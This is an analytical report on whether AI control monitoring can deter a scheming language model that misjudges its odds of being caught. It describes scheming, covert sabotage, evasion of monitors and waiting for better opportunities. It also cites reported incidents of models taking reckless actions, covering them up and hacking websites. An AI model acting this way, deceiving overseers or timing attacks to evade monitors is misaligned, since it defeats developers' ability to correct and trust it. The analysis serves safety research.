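# Whether AI control can deter a misaligned model that misjudges its odds of success

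## What it means to deter a scheming model

AI control is the part of AI safety that tries to keep a model from causing serious harm even if the model is scheming. A scheming model pursues goals its developers would reject and hides this from them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 report for policymakers, defines scheming almost identically, as covert pursuit of misaligned goals "while maintaining appearances of alignment". One argument that such a model would be safe is that it will behave because it expects to get caught if it doesn't. This argument relies on deterrence, which may fail if the model misjudges its chances, a problem familiar from the study of war.

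Scheming is hard to detect because developers learn about a model mostly by watching what it does, and a model that hid its goals well would pass their tests. People who work on AI control therefore assume the model is scheming and ask what it could do without being caught or stopped. Their measures include limits on what the model can access, isolated machines, human approval for risky steps, and monitoring, in which a person or a second AI system reads what the model does and flags anything suspicious.

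Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to fix a fault in the checkout page of a company's online shop. The agent writes a patch, tests it and submits it. One monitor reads the patch before it goes live and can reject it. Another reads the agent's logs overnight and passes anything odd to staff, who can undo the change, search for others like it, and retrain or withdraw the model. A scheming model could hide a security weakness in the patch. This would be an attempt, which means a harmful act against its developers' wishes that the model could have refrained from, so an honest bug doesn't count, however much harm it does.

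### Prevention and deterrence

Deterrence stops an act by making the actor expect to end up worse off for it, whereas prevention stops the act, or its harm, whatever the actor expects. For example, a locked door prevents burglary, while a sign warning of cameras deters only the burglars who read and believe it.

The same monitor can both block attacks and deter them. Suppose the monitor on the checkout page rejects 70 of every 100 patches that contain a hidden weakness. If the agent submits 100 such patches, 30 go live, whatever the agent believes about the monitor. Now suppose the agent believes the monitor catches 95 in 100 and decides the risk is not worth taking. It submits none, so none go live, even though the monitor still catches only 70 in 100. Deterrence keeps out the other 30, but only until the agent lowers its estimate enough to try.

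A simple product shows where each effect enters:

expected harm = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (harm if it succeeds)

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, separately estimates the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds, since harm requires both. The first estimate uses evidence about the model's alignment, and the second uses evidence about monitoring and security. Deterrence lowers the chance of an attempt, while prevention lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.

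A model may not try to subvert its controls because it has good character and no goal that an attempt would serve, or because it has such a goal but expects to fail. The model is deterred only in the second case, but the two cases look the same in the logs. If the monitor breaks down, a model without bad goals will keep behaving well, while a deterred model that notices the breakdown may not.

Monitors that read logs after the event are harder to classify. If the overnight monitor finds the weakness in the checkout page before any thief does, staff remove it and so prevent the harm, whatever the agent expected. But if the agent has sent the customer database to a stranger, nobody can undo that the next morning, though staff can prevent the next leak by withdrawing the model. The monitor could have stopped the first leak only by deterring the agent, which would have had to expect staff to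 find out. Anthropic limits its own claim in much the same way, calling its after-the-fact monitoring a significant layer of defence "against the threats that we can recover from".

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from deterrence runs as follows.

1. The model weighs the consequences of an attempt before it makes one.
2. The model expects a high chance of getting caught. *(This premise needs accurate self-assessment.)*
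3. The model prefers holding back to getting caught.
4. So the model holds back.

In this report, what a model "expects" means the probability it outputs when asked, or the probability its choices imply. The argument does not depend on whether the model has an inner life.

Premise 1 is less safe than it looks. The worrying incidents that Anthropic describes with Mythos Preview mostly involved the model taking reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task a user had set. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to cover up what they had done. A model that deletes an obstacle because it is in the way may never have weighed the gain against the risk, and if so, the threat of detection would not deter it. Whether models respond to such threats at all has to be tested by experiment and can't be assumed from economics textbooks.

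*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a capable AI system outside human control is unlikely to be deterrable, because deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Once the system can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. This is a fair objection to deterring a system that has already escaped, but it is much weaker when the model still runs on its developer's machines. The developer can then retrain the model or switch it off, and a model that cares about its future has reason to avoid both.

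Premise 3 is that the model cares about getting caught because it would set back the model's own goals. A model that wants to influence the world for years loses a lot if staff retrain it, while one that wants only to finish today's task loses little. A model that its developer plans to replace next month anyway might also lose little.

Premise 2 is the easiest premise to mistake for something a developer has already shown. It concerns the perceived odds, which are the probability of success that the model itself assigns to an attempt. A developer can estimate the true odds, the actual probability that an attempt would succeed, by measuring how often its monitors catch staged attacks. If they catch 90%, the true odds are 10%, assuming every attempt either succeeds or gets caught. This measurement supports Premise 2 only if the model's own estimate of the catch rate is also near 90%.

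A model's estimate of its odds can be wrong because it misjudges the monitor or its own skill. The agent at the online shop may know exactly which patches the monitor reads and still overrate its ability to write one that looks innocent. Or it may judge its ability correctly but not know how good the monitor is. Developers have reasons to withhold that information. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences against Mythos Preview rely to a significant extent on obscurity, and it leaves their known weaknesses out of the public version of its assessment to keep them out of future training data. This secrecy is sensible for prevention but complicates deterrence, because a model that has to guess how strong the monitoring is can guess too low as easily as too high.

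The premises also don't guarantee the conclusion, because a model could expect to get caught, dislike the prospect and still act if the prize is large enough. The chance of getting caught needed to deter a model depends on its action threshold, the perceived odds of success above which it prefers making an attempt to holding back.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates can be wrong on average, and they can also fail to separate good opportunities from bad ones. An agent can have either fault without the other.

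An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a calibrated agent completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of completing. Overconfidence about an attempt is the amount by which the agent's perceived odds of success exceed its true odds. Discrimination is the agent's ability to tell tasks it will succeed at from tasks it will fail, regardless of how far off its probabilities are on average.

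Three coding agents each attempt the same ten repairs. Before each repair, the agent states the chance that its patch will pass the tests. All three succeed at repairs 1 to 5 and fail at repairs 6 to 10.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance for repairs 1–5 (all succeed) | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Stated chance for repairs 6–10 (all fail) | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Average stated chance | 50% | 80% | 80% |
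| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average overconfidence | none | 30 points | 30 points |
| Discrimination | none | perfect | none |

Agent A's average estimate matches its success rate, but its estimates don't distinguish the repairs that will work from those that won't. Agents B and C are both overconfident by 30 points, but B gives every success a higher estimate than every failure, while C's estimates don't separate the two.

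Suppose the ten tasks were attempts at sabotage, and each agent acted whenever its stated chance of success was above 75%. Agent A would do nothing. Agent B would make five attempts and succeed at all of them. Agent C would make ten attempts and get caught five times. This difference between B and C matters more than the fact that both are overconfident by 30 points, and we couldn't infer it from their overconfidence alone.

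### What published safety arguments rely on

Few published safety arguments rely on deterrence alone. Most do not depend on what the model expects, because they either conclude that the model cannot cause the harm or assume that it will try.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) propose three arguments that a developer could make: the model is incapable of scheming, it is incapable of doing harm by scheming, or control measures would prevent unacceptable outcomes "even if the AI systems intentionally attempted to subvert them". The last argument, which they call Harm Control, relies on prevention alone. It assumes an attempt at subversion, so it doesn't depend on how the model judges its odds of success. Evidence that the model is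 reasonably aligned can also support the case. None of the three arguments depends on deterring the model, though Balesni and colleagues concede that many of the underlying assumptions lack confident support.

Company reports are messier. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports give the reasoning in enough detail to check, but OpenAI or Google DeepMind may argue differently.

In a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) made three general claims: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. The report then examined nine routes to catastrophe and graded the factors that made each one unlikely. It graded the model's lack of inclination as a strong or moderate factor on all nine, and monitoring and related safeguards as strong on one, moderate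 on five and weak on three. It did not list fear of detection as a factor.

The monitoring described in the pilot report relies on detecting sabotage and responding to it. A handful of clear attempts could lead Anthropic to pull the model from key work, modify it heavily or watch it far more closely. To prevent this, the model would have to avoid several kinds of mistake, including misjudging how intense and effective the monitoring is. Anthropic therefore treats the model's misjudgements as helpful. That is reasonable when sabotage takes many steps, since each error is another chance to catch it. Anthropic says the evidence is less reassuring about harm from one-off actions. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

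The pattern continued into 2026. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists four general claims against the risk of sabotage. The first is that models trained by Anthropic's standard practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also cited limits on the model's abilities, including its ability to reason without leaving a readable trace.

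The April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview introduces restraint as a problem. Anthropic considers a misaligned model that decides it must not get caught, and so does nothing, or acts only in ways that stay unnoticed for months after release. Such a model's clean record would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models up to Opus 4.6 were like this, because it would have expected some intermediate failures to give them away. This reasoning is plausible for clumsy models but gets weaker as models improve. Deterrence, where it works, also weakens the other half of the safety argument, because the more effective it is, the less a clean record shows about whether the model is aligned.

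Anthropic also found some evidence that Mythos Preview cannot reliably pick good opportunities for covert action, which is poor discrimination in the terms above. Anthropic considers this reassuring, and it does support an argument based on prevention, because a model that chooses its moments badly will tend to get caught. But it weakens an argument based on deterrence, since the model might act when an accurate view of its odds would have stopped it.

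A calculation in the April assessment shows how far Anthropic's reasoning is from deterrence. Anthropic expects a model that makes one attempt to usually make several, which gives the monitors several chances. If the model has *n* good opportunities and acts on each independently with the same probability, it is most likely to make exactly one attempt when that probability is 1/*n*. The chance of exactly one attempt is then (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), which is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as *n* grows. More often than not, then, the model makes either no attempt or at least two. The arithmetic is right, but the result holds only if the decisions are roughly independent. A model that satisfied premise 1 of the deterrence argument would compare its opportunities and wait for the one with the best perceived odds, so the calculation doesn't apply to the models that argument is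 about.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most elaborately structured in the series, with eight numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, or that Anthropic would probably mitigate the harm. None of the eight is that a misaligned model would hold back for fear of the consequences. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic nonetheless raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Outside scrutiny has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the text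 of Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic's August categories separate pervasive misalignment, which shows up across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic is less confident about the second. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the "context" could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or simply that it stands to gain a lot. A deterred schemer fits this description because it is harmless whenever it thinks its odds are poor, and testers are likely to see only those situations.

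The same critic doubts that Anthropic would notice an attempt as reliably as its argument requires. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review. If that case is representative, a model that thought it was unlikely to be caught might not be overconfident.

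The broader surveys of AI risk add little on restraint. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a list of warning signs and a scale of alert levels for noticing and responding to trouble. According to miclchen's informal literature review, *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which a panel of experts writes for governments, notes that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk but are improving in relevant areas. That is an argument from inability, and it would no longer hold if systems gained those capabilities.

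*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) explicitly proposes deterrence. It would give an AI system a worldview, "Simulation Theology", in which its world is a simulation that exists for humanity's sake and an observer sees every plan. In this worldview, harming humanity makes the observer more likely to end the simulation, and the AI with it. Premise 2 would then hold in every situation, because the AI would always believe it was being watched. The proposal acknowledges that the strength of the deterrent depends on how much credence the AI gives the story, so the planned experiments would measure that credence directly. It also acknowledges a known vulnerability, which is that an agent may discount small probabilities of large losses. Even in this proposal, deterrence is the second line of defence, behind the hope that the AI will come to share the purpose of protecting humanity.

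A safety argument is therefore more likely to rely on deterrence without naming it than to present it as the main claim. Reviewers can look for it wherever a developer offers after-the-fact monitoring as protection against an irreversible act. Unless the developer also shows that the model cannot carry out the act or does not want to, protection against the first such act depends on premise 2.

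## Calculating when a model would act

A model that considers an attempt is comparing a gamble with a safer alternative. Let S be the value it places on success, F the value it places on getting caught, and H the value it places on holding back. If the model gives the attempt a probability *p* of success and weighs each outcome by its probability, the attempt is worth *p*S + (1 − *p*)F to it. It acts when this is more than H. Solving for *p* gives the action threshold:

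act if *p* > (H − F) / (S − F)

The formula assumes that the model prefers success to getting caught. Adding the same number to all three values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold, so the units don't matter. Whatever its odds, the model never acts if H is above S, and always acts if H is below F, because it then has nothing to lose.

Suppose that S = 100, F = 0 and H = 60 for the coding agent at the online shop, which makes its threshold 60%. If the monitors catch 80% of attempts, the true odds of success are 20%. A calibrated agent expects 20 from an attempt and 60 from holding back, so it holds back. An agent with the same goals and the same monitors that thinks its odds are 70% expects 70 from an attempt, so it acts. Deterrence in this example can survive up to 40 percentage points of overconfidence, the gap between the true odds and the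 threshold.

That margin can disappear without any change in the monitoring. If the agent comes to expect that staff will retrain it next week whatever it does, holding back is worth less to it. If H falls to 20, the threshold falls to 20%, and even the calibrated agent is indifferent between acting and holding back. A bigger prize also lowers the threshold. With H back at 60 and S raised to 1,000, the threshold is 6%, and even a calibrated agent would act at odds of 20%.

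F should be an average over all failed attempts, including those that aren't caught. If half of the agent's failures go unnoticed and leave it as well off as if it had held back, the average value of failing is 30 rather than 0, and the threshold falls from 60% to 43%. A monitor therefore deters less than its catch rate suggests if it blocks bad patches but nobody asks where they came from.

### Where the three values come from

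In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same choice without algebra. An AI "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. H corresponds to how satisfied the AI is with the non-rogue option, and how much it dislikes failing determines F. Carlsmith splits S into ambition, which is how much the AI values the power it would gain, and inhibition, which is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it.

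Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run afterwards. At those odds, she steals only if she values her current life less than the midpoint between success and failure. If failure is worth 0 to her and success 100, she would steal if her current life were worth 40, but not if it were worth 60. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 25, and her current life is worth 60, the chance of success she needs before she would steal rises from 60% to 80%.

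Much of the older literature on AI risk did not do this calculation. According to Carlsmith, it focused on a superintelligent system with a "decisive strategic advantage", which could take over the world so easily that it did not need to worry about failing. When *p* is close to 1, almost any gain from success is enough, and miscalibration hardly matters. This changes once failure is a real possibility. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the argument, Carlsmith discusses a familiar thought experiment in which an AI tasked with making one paperclip seizes the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. He points out that the attempt would look much less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance of shutdown and a destroyed paperclip. In the terms used here, H might be 99.5 on a scale where S is 100. The threshold would then be 99.5%,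 so a 99% chance of success would not be enough.

The earlier essay also assumes that the AI's estimate of its chances of success is "at least decently well-calibrated". Carlsmith says the assumption can be relaxed, but that people who hold the standard worry about power-seeking should be happy to grant it. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that a competent AI could be dangerous, but an argument from deterrence can't simply assume this, because premise 2 depends on it.

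People who commented on the same essay disagree about H. One commenter expects a misaligned AI to place almost no value on its best benign alternative, because its values would barely overlap with ours. H and the threshold would then both be close to 0 on the scale above. Another argues that even an AI with quite alien goals could get much of what it wants by selling its labour and accumulating wealth lawfully, while avoiding the losses and risks of a fight, so H would be high. Staged attacks let a developer estimate the true odds, but developers have no comparably direct way to measure H in a model that hides its goals.

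The threshold H also depends on what the model believes. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, notes that a promised reward for cooperation has no effect on an AI that doesn't believe the promise. A threat to retrain the AI also has no effect if the AI doesn't believe it. A model can therefore misjudge its threshold as well as its odds, although the calculations below treat the threshold as fixed.

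### What many opportunities do

The agent that perceived odds of 70% had made one large mistake, but a model in wide use might meet thousands of opportunities, overrating its odds in some and underrating them in others. Suppose the true odds are always 20%, and the agent's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points. About two thirds of its estimates then lie between 5% and 35%. A few fall below zero, which is impossible for a probability, but only the high estimates matter for the threshold.

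The agent acts only if it overrates its odds by more than 40 percentage points, or 2.67 standard deviations. The probability of such an error is about 0.4% for any one opportunity. If *q* is this probability and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in *n* opportunities is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is about 98% for 1,000 opportunities.

If every estimate is also biased upward by 20 points, the average perceived odds are 40%. That is still well below the threshold, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would conclude that the agent was deterred. But a random overestimate of another 20 points is now enough to reach the threshold. The probability that the agent's estimate crosses it is about 9% for one opportunity and about 62% for at least one of ten.

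| Number of opportunities | Independent errors, no bias | Independent errors, 20-point bias | One error common to all, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 32% | over 99% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 98% | over 99% | 0.4% |

The last column is flat because an agent that makes the same error every time acts on either every opportunity or none. Extra opportunities therefore don't change the probability of at least one attempt, but they do increase the number of attempts if the agent acts. In both columns without bias, 1,000 opportunities lead to 3.8 attempts on average. With independent errors, there will almost certainly be at least one attempt, and typically a few scattered ones. With a common error, there is a 99.6% chance of no attempts and a 0.4% chance of 1,000.

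Which column describes copies of one model depends on how far they share their mistakes. Copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so they share whatever training taught them about monitors and their own skill. If training led the agent to believe that the overnight monitor reads only one log in ten, every copy believes it. But each copy also sees a different patch, codebase and set of instructions, and language models usually produce text with some randomness, so two copies may disagree even about the same patch. Carlsmith considers copies of the same weights highly correlated in their alignment. If one copy is scheming, the others probably are too, but they won't necessarily all misjudge the same opportunity.

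The true figure for copies is therefore probably somewhere between the columns. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all copies and half is independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 opportunities is about 31%. This is much lower than 98% but about 80 times the chance for a single opportunity. I would not treat either extreme as a safe default, and a developer would have to measure how much of the variance is common.

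Tests reveal a bias shared by every copy much more easily than rare independent errors. If every copy overrates its odds by 50 points, a handful of staged opportunities will expose the bias, provided the copies believe the opportunities are real. But a developer who staged 100 opportunities for the unbiased agent would have a 68% chance of seeing no attempt. The developer could then release the agent into a setting with 1,000 opportunities, where an attempt is nearly certain.

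### Why the attempts that occur come from overestimates

In the unbiased case, the agent's errors average zero over all its opportunities, but not over the ones it acts on, because it passes up the opportunities it underrates. When it makes an attempt, it perceives its odds of success as about 65% on average, while the true odds are 20%.

Real opportunities also differ in quality. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 have true odds of 20% and the other ten have true odds of 70%. An agent with a threshold of 60% and perfect judgement would take only the ten. If its estimates contain errors but are right on average, it takes seven or eight of the good opportunities and about four of the bad ones, so roughly a third of its attempts are mistakes. If it overestimates its odds by 20 points on average, it takes nearly all of the good ones and about 90 of the bad ones, so nine attempts in ten are mistakes,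 because there are far more bad opportunities than good ones.

Economists know this effect from auctions. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, after noticing that drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid companies less than they expected. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the effect with an example in which several companies bid for a tract worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner tends to have overestimated. It may lose money or just earn less than it expected.

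The winning bidder can overpay even when bidders underestimate an item's value on average. In an experiment Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8.00. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Similarly, a model that underestimates its odds on average can still overestimate them on some occasions and act. If the agent's estimates were 10 points too low on average, with the same spread as before, it would still have a 35% chance of making at least one attempt in 1,000 independent opportunities.

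More bidders make the winner's curse worse, much as more opportunities do. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, small groups of bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicted for rational bidders. Groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One analysis of leases in the Gulf of Mexico found average losses. Another, which used different assumptions about prices and discount rates, found profits but concluded that 12 of 18 bidders would have done better to bid less.

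The auction is only an analogy, because a scheming model isn't bidding against anyone. But choosing the best of several noisy estimates leads to disappointment on average even when one person makes all the estimates, an effect that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) lists separately as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* starts with an executive who is sceptical of an investment her analysts recommend, even though their analysis looks fair and unbiased. Her scepticism is justified if they chose the investment because it had the highest estimate. A model that searches through a hundred ways to hide a weakness in a patch and picks the one that looks safest has the same reason to doubt its choice, even though it made the estimates itself.

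Dan Altman applied this reasoning to war in *The Strategist's Curse* (Security Studies, 2015). Leaders can choose among many strategies and will misjudge some of them. They are more likely to carry out the ones they overrate, so states can go to war with false optimism even if their leaders have no general tendency to overestimate. This makes evidence from wars harder to interpret, and the same is true of incidents involving models. If investigators find that a model was badly overconfident every time it made an attempt, they can't conclude that it is overconfident in general. They would also need its estimates for the opportunities it didn't take.

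An agent can avoid the curse if it asks how often opportunities that look this good turn out to be good. Suppose true odds vary around an average of 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points as before. The best correction then keeps only about 31% of the gap between its first estimate and the average:

10² / (10² + 15²) ≈ 0.31

A first estimate of 65% shrinks to about 34%, so the agent doesn't act. Calibration requires this correction at the top of the range even when an agent's errors average zero, because attempts first rated at 65% succeed much less often than that.

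People are bad at making this correction. Thaler reports an experiment in which 69 business students bid for a company whose owners knew its value and would accept only offers at or above it. Any positive bid lost money on average. After 20 rounds with feedback and real payments, five of the 69 had learned to bid a dollar or less. In another laboratory auction, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that didn't help in an unfamiliar setting.

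Technical training does not reliably prevent this mistake either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to recommend decisions. All but two evaluated the benefits with a method whose results the winner's curse inflates, because it uses a model estimated from the data to work out what would have happened under other decisions. A language model has probably read about the winner's curse, but some of these researchers presumably had too, and knowing about an effect does not ensure that one corrects for it in a particular case.

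### When the assumptions fail

The threshold formula assumes that the model reasons by expected value, has stable goals and faces one decision at a time, but any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Carlsmith assumes only that the AI considers how likely different outcomes are and gives more weight to the likelier ones, which is a weaker assumption than expected-value reasoning. Such a model would usually still have a threshold of perceived odds above which it acts, but the formula might not give the right number. For example, if the model treats a small chance of disaster as no chance at all, it will act at odds below the formula's threshold when F is very bad. A model that refuses certain acts whatever it expects to gain departs further from expected-value reasoning. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety we get from shaping an AI's motivations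 will rest on this kind of refusal, which applies to actions rather than long-term outcomes. If the refusal holds, the model has no threshold, and overconfidence about its odds does no harm. A reckless model, for which premise 1 fails, has no threshold either.

If the model's goals shift between conversations, so do S, F and H. Suppose its threshold varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, independently of its errors about the odds. The chance that it acts on any one opportunity rises from 0.4% to about 3%, because an unusually high estimate, an unusually low threshold or a combination of the two can now lead it to act. Unstable goals may also make the model less effective, so it might start more attempts but finish fewer of them. Carlsmith lists "adequate execution coherence" among the conditions for going rogue, since an AI that abandons its plan halfway won't get the power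 it wanted.

If the agent may get another chance to act, the value of holding back today includes the value of that chance. Suppose it expects one more opportunity, which is equally likely to offer perceived odds of 90% or 20%. It would act at 90%, which is worth 90, and hold back at 20%, keeping the 60 it gets by not acting. Waiting is therefore worth 75 on average, and today's threshold rises from 60% to 75%. An agent is easier to deter now if it expects better chances later, but it has less reason to wait if it expects its developer to replace it soon.

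An attempt may take many steps, and small errors in estimating the odds of each step compound. If a plan needs ten steps to go right and each independently has an 85% chance, the plan's true odds of success are about 20%. If the agent puts each step at 95%, it will estimate the plan's odds at about 60%, which is right at its threshold. Overestimating each step by ten points thus leads it to overestimate the whole plan by 40. An agent that can stop and reassess after each step may catch the error in time, but it might already have left evidence behind.

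Catching one copy can also change how the others act. If they find out, they may expect retraining whether or not they behave. As in the earlier case, H would then fall to 20 and the threshold would fall to the true odds of 20%, leaving a calibrated agent indifferent. But an agent with unbiased errors overestimates its odds half the time, so it would act on about half of its remaining opportunities, compared with one in 260 before. A developer who catches one copy therefore has a reason to suspend the others before they find out.

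## What war theory says about fighting on mistaken odds

So far, this report has considered only one party's calculation, in which a model compares its perceived odds with its action threshold. Political scientists have studied a two-sided version of the problem for decades, because states that go to war often seem to expect gains that they could not both get. Their theory shows how large a mistake has to be before it leads to a fight, and which mistakes a rational opponent would correct. Much of this applies to a monitored model, but the best-known idea, that war comes from optimism on both sides, does not.

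### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when they could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance to the outcome they expect. Each side's belief that it would gain more than it lost doesn't explain war, because some settlement would still have left both better off than fighting. A theory of war has to explain why they didn't reach such a settlement. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and asks what could stop two rational states from reaching one.

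Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy 20% of it. The winner would get 0.8, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Each side would do better with any share above 0.4, so both prefer a settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6, and B the rest, to war. These settlements make up the bargaining range, and its width of 0.2 equals the amount the war would destroy.

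Now suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war and refuses anything less. Together they demand 1.12 of a prize worth 1, so no deal can satisfy both. This is mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of what they would gain by fighting add up to more than the prize is worth.

More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at *a*, B puts its own at *b*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, then a deal exists only if (*a* + *b*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1. When war destroys 20% of the prize, a deal is possible as long as the two estimates add up to less than 125%.

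| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.56 | none |
| 90% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.40 | none |

Mutual optimism can arise when only one side is wrong. If the true odds are even, B's estimate in the last row is correct, and A's error alone rules out every deal. The table also shows that states can disagree quite a lot and still settle. The more destructive the war would be, the larger their errors can be without preventing a deal. If it destroyed half the prize, two sides that were each almost certain of victory could still find a deal. Similarly, the more a model has to lose by getting caught, the more it can overestimate its odds and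 still be deterred.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, the sides know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, they don't like gambling for its own sake, so each would take half the prize over a 50% chance of all of it. Third, they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks states can nearly always do this in principle, by adding money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

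An AI system might not meet the assumption that neither side likes to gamble. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's theory to conflicts between advanced AI systems and points out that training could select for preferences that make conflict more attractive. A risk-seeking system would be more willing to accept the possible losses. A spiteful system would count harm to its opponent as a gain, which would offset some of its own losses.

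### Private information and plain error

The historian Geoffrey Blainey writes that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon quotes this line and finds three possible sources of such disagreement. Emotion can distort an estimate, for example when leaders come to believe that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. War is also complicated enough that competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts. Finally, each side may have private information, such as the quality of its troops or what its allies will do.

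In the strict sense that game theorists use, rational agents with the same information arrive at the same probabilities, so only private information is consistent with rationality. We can call mistakes that come from emotion or complexity plain error. Blainey's own explanation relied on plain error, since he blamed "moods which cannot be grounded in fact".

The coding agent could make either sort of mistake. If it misjudges the monitor because only the developer knows how the monitor works, the disagreement comes from private information and would disappear if the developer explained the monitor to the agent and the agent believed it. If the agent overrates its own skill, the mistake is plain error, and more facts about the monitor might not correct it. Either mistake can make premise 2, that the model expects a high chance of getting caught, false, but Fearon's theory of rational war covers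 only the first.

Fearon's first mechanism is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, the two sides could share what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal. But a state that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength, and one that plans a surprise has reason to hide it. Words alone can't solve this. If state A gave way whenever state B sounded determined, B would sound determined whatever its real intentions, and A would learn nothing. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker or less willing state wouldn't risk, such as mobilising its army, and doing so can itself cause a war.

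Fearon illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies but no good way to correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

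Developers who keep the details of their monitoring secret face the same difficulty, because the details most likely to convince a scheming model that it would get caught would also help it avoid getting caught. A developer can announce that its monitors are excellent, but a scheming model would have reason to doubt this, since the developer would want it to believe the claim even if the monitors were poor.

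A rational state can also start a war when it fully agrees with its opponent about who would win. It may misjudge how much the opponent cares about the prize or how much suffering the opponent would accept, and so demand too much. Fearon makes this point against Blainey's view that states which agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to fight. Similarly, a developer may not know H, the value a model places on holding back. It could then know the model's perceived odds exactly and still not know whether they were above the model's threshold.

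### Commitment problems

In Fearon's second mechanism, two sides may fight even though both see a deal they prefer to war, because one of them would later have reason to break it. This can happen without error or private information.

Suppose A and B divide 100 every year for ten years. B has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on. A war destroys a fifth of everything still to be divided, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 800 = 480 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this year. From next year A will offer only what B could then get by fighting, which is 16 a year, so B ends up with at most 100 + 9 × 16 = 244. B therefore attacks. An even split every year would have given each side 500, which is more than either expects from war, but B can't trust A to keep to that split once A is stronger.

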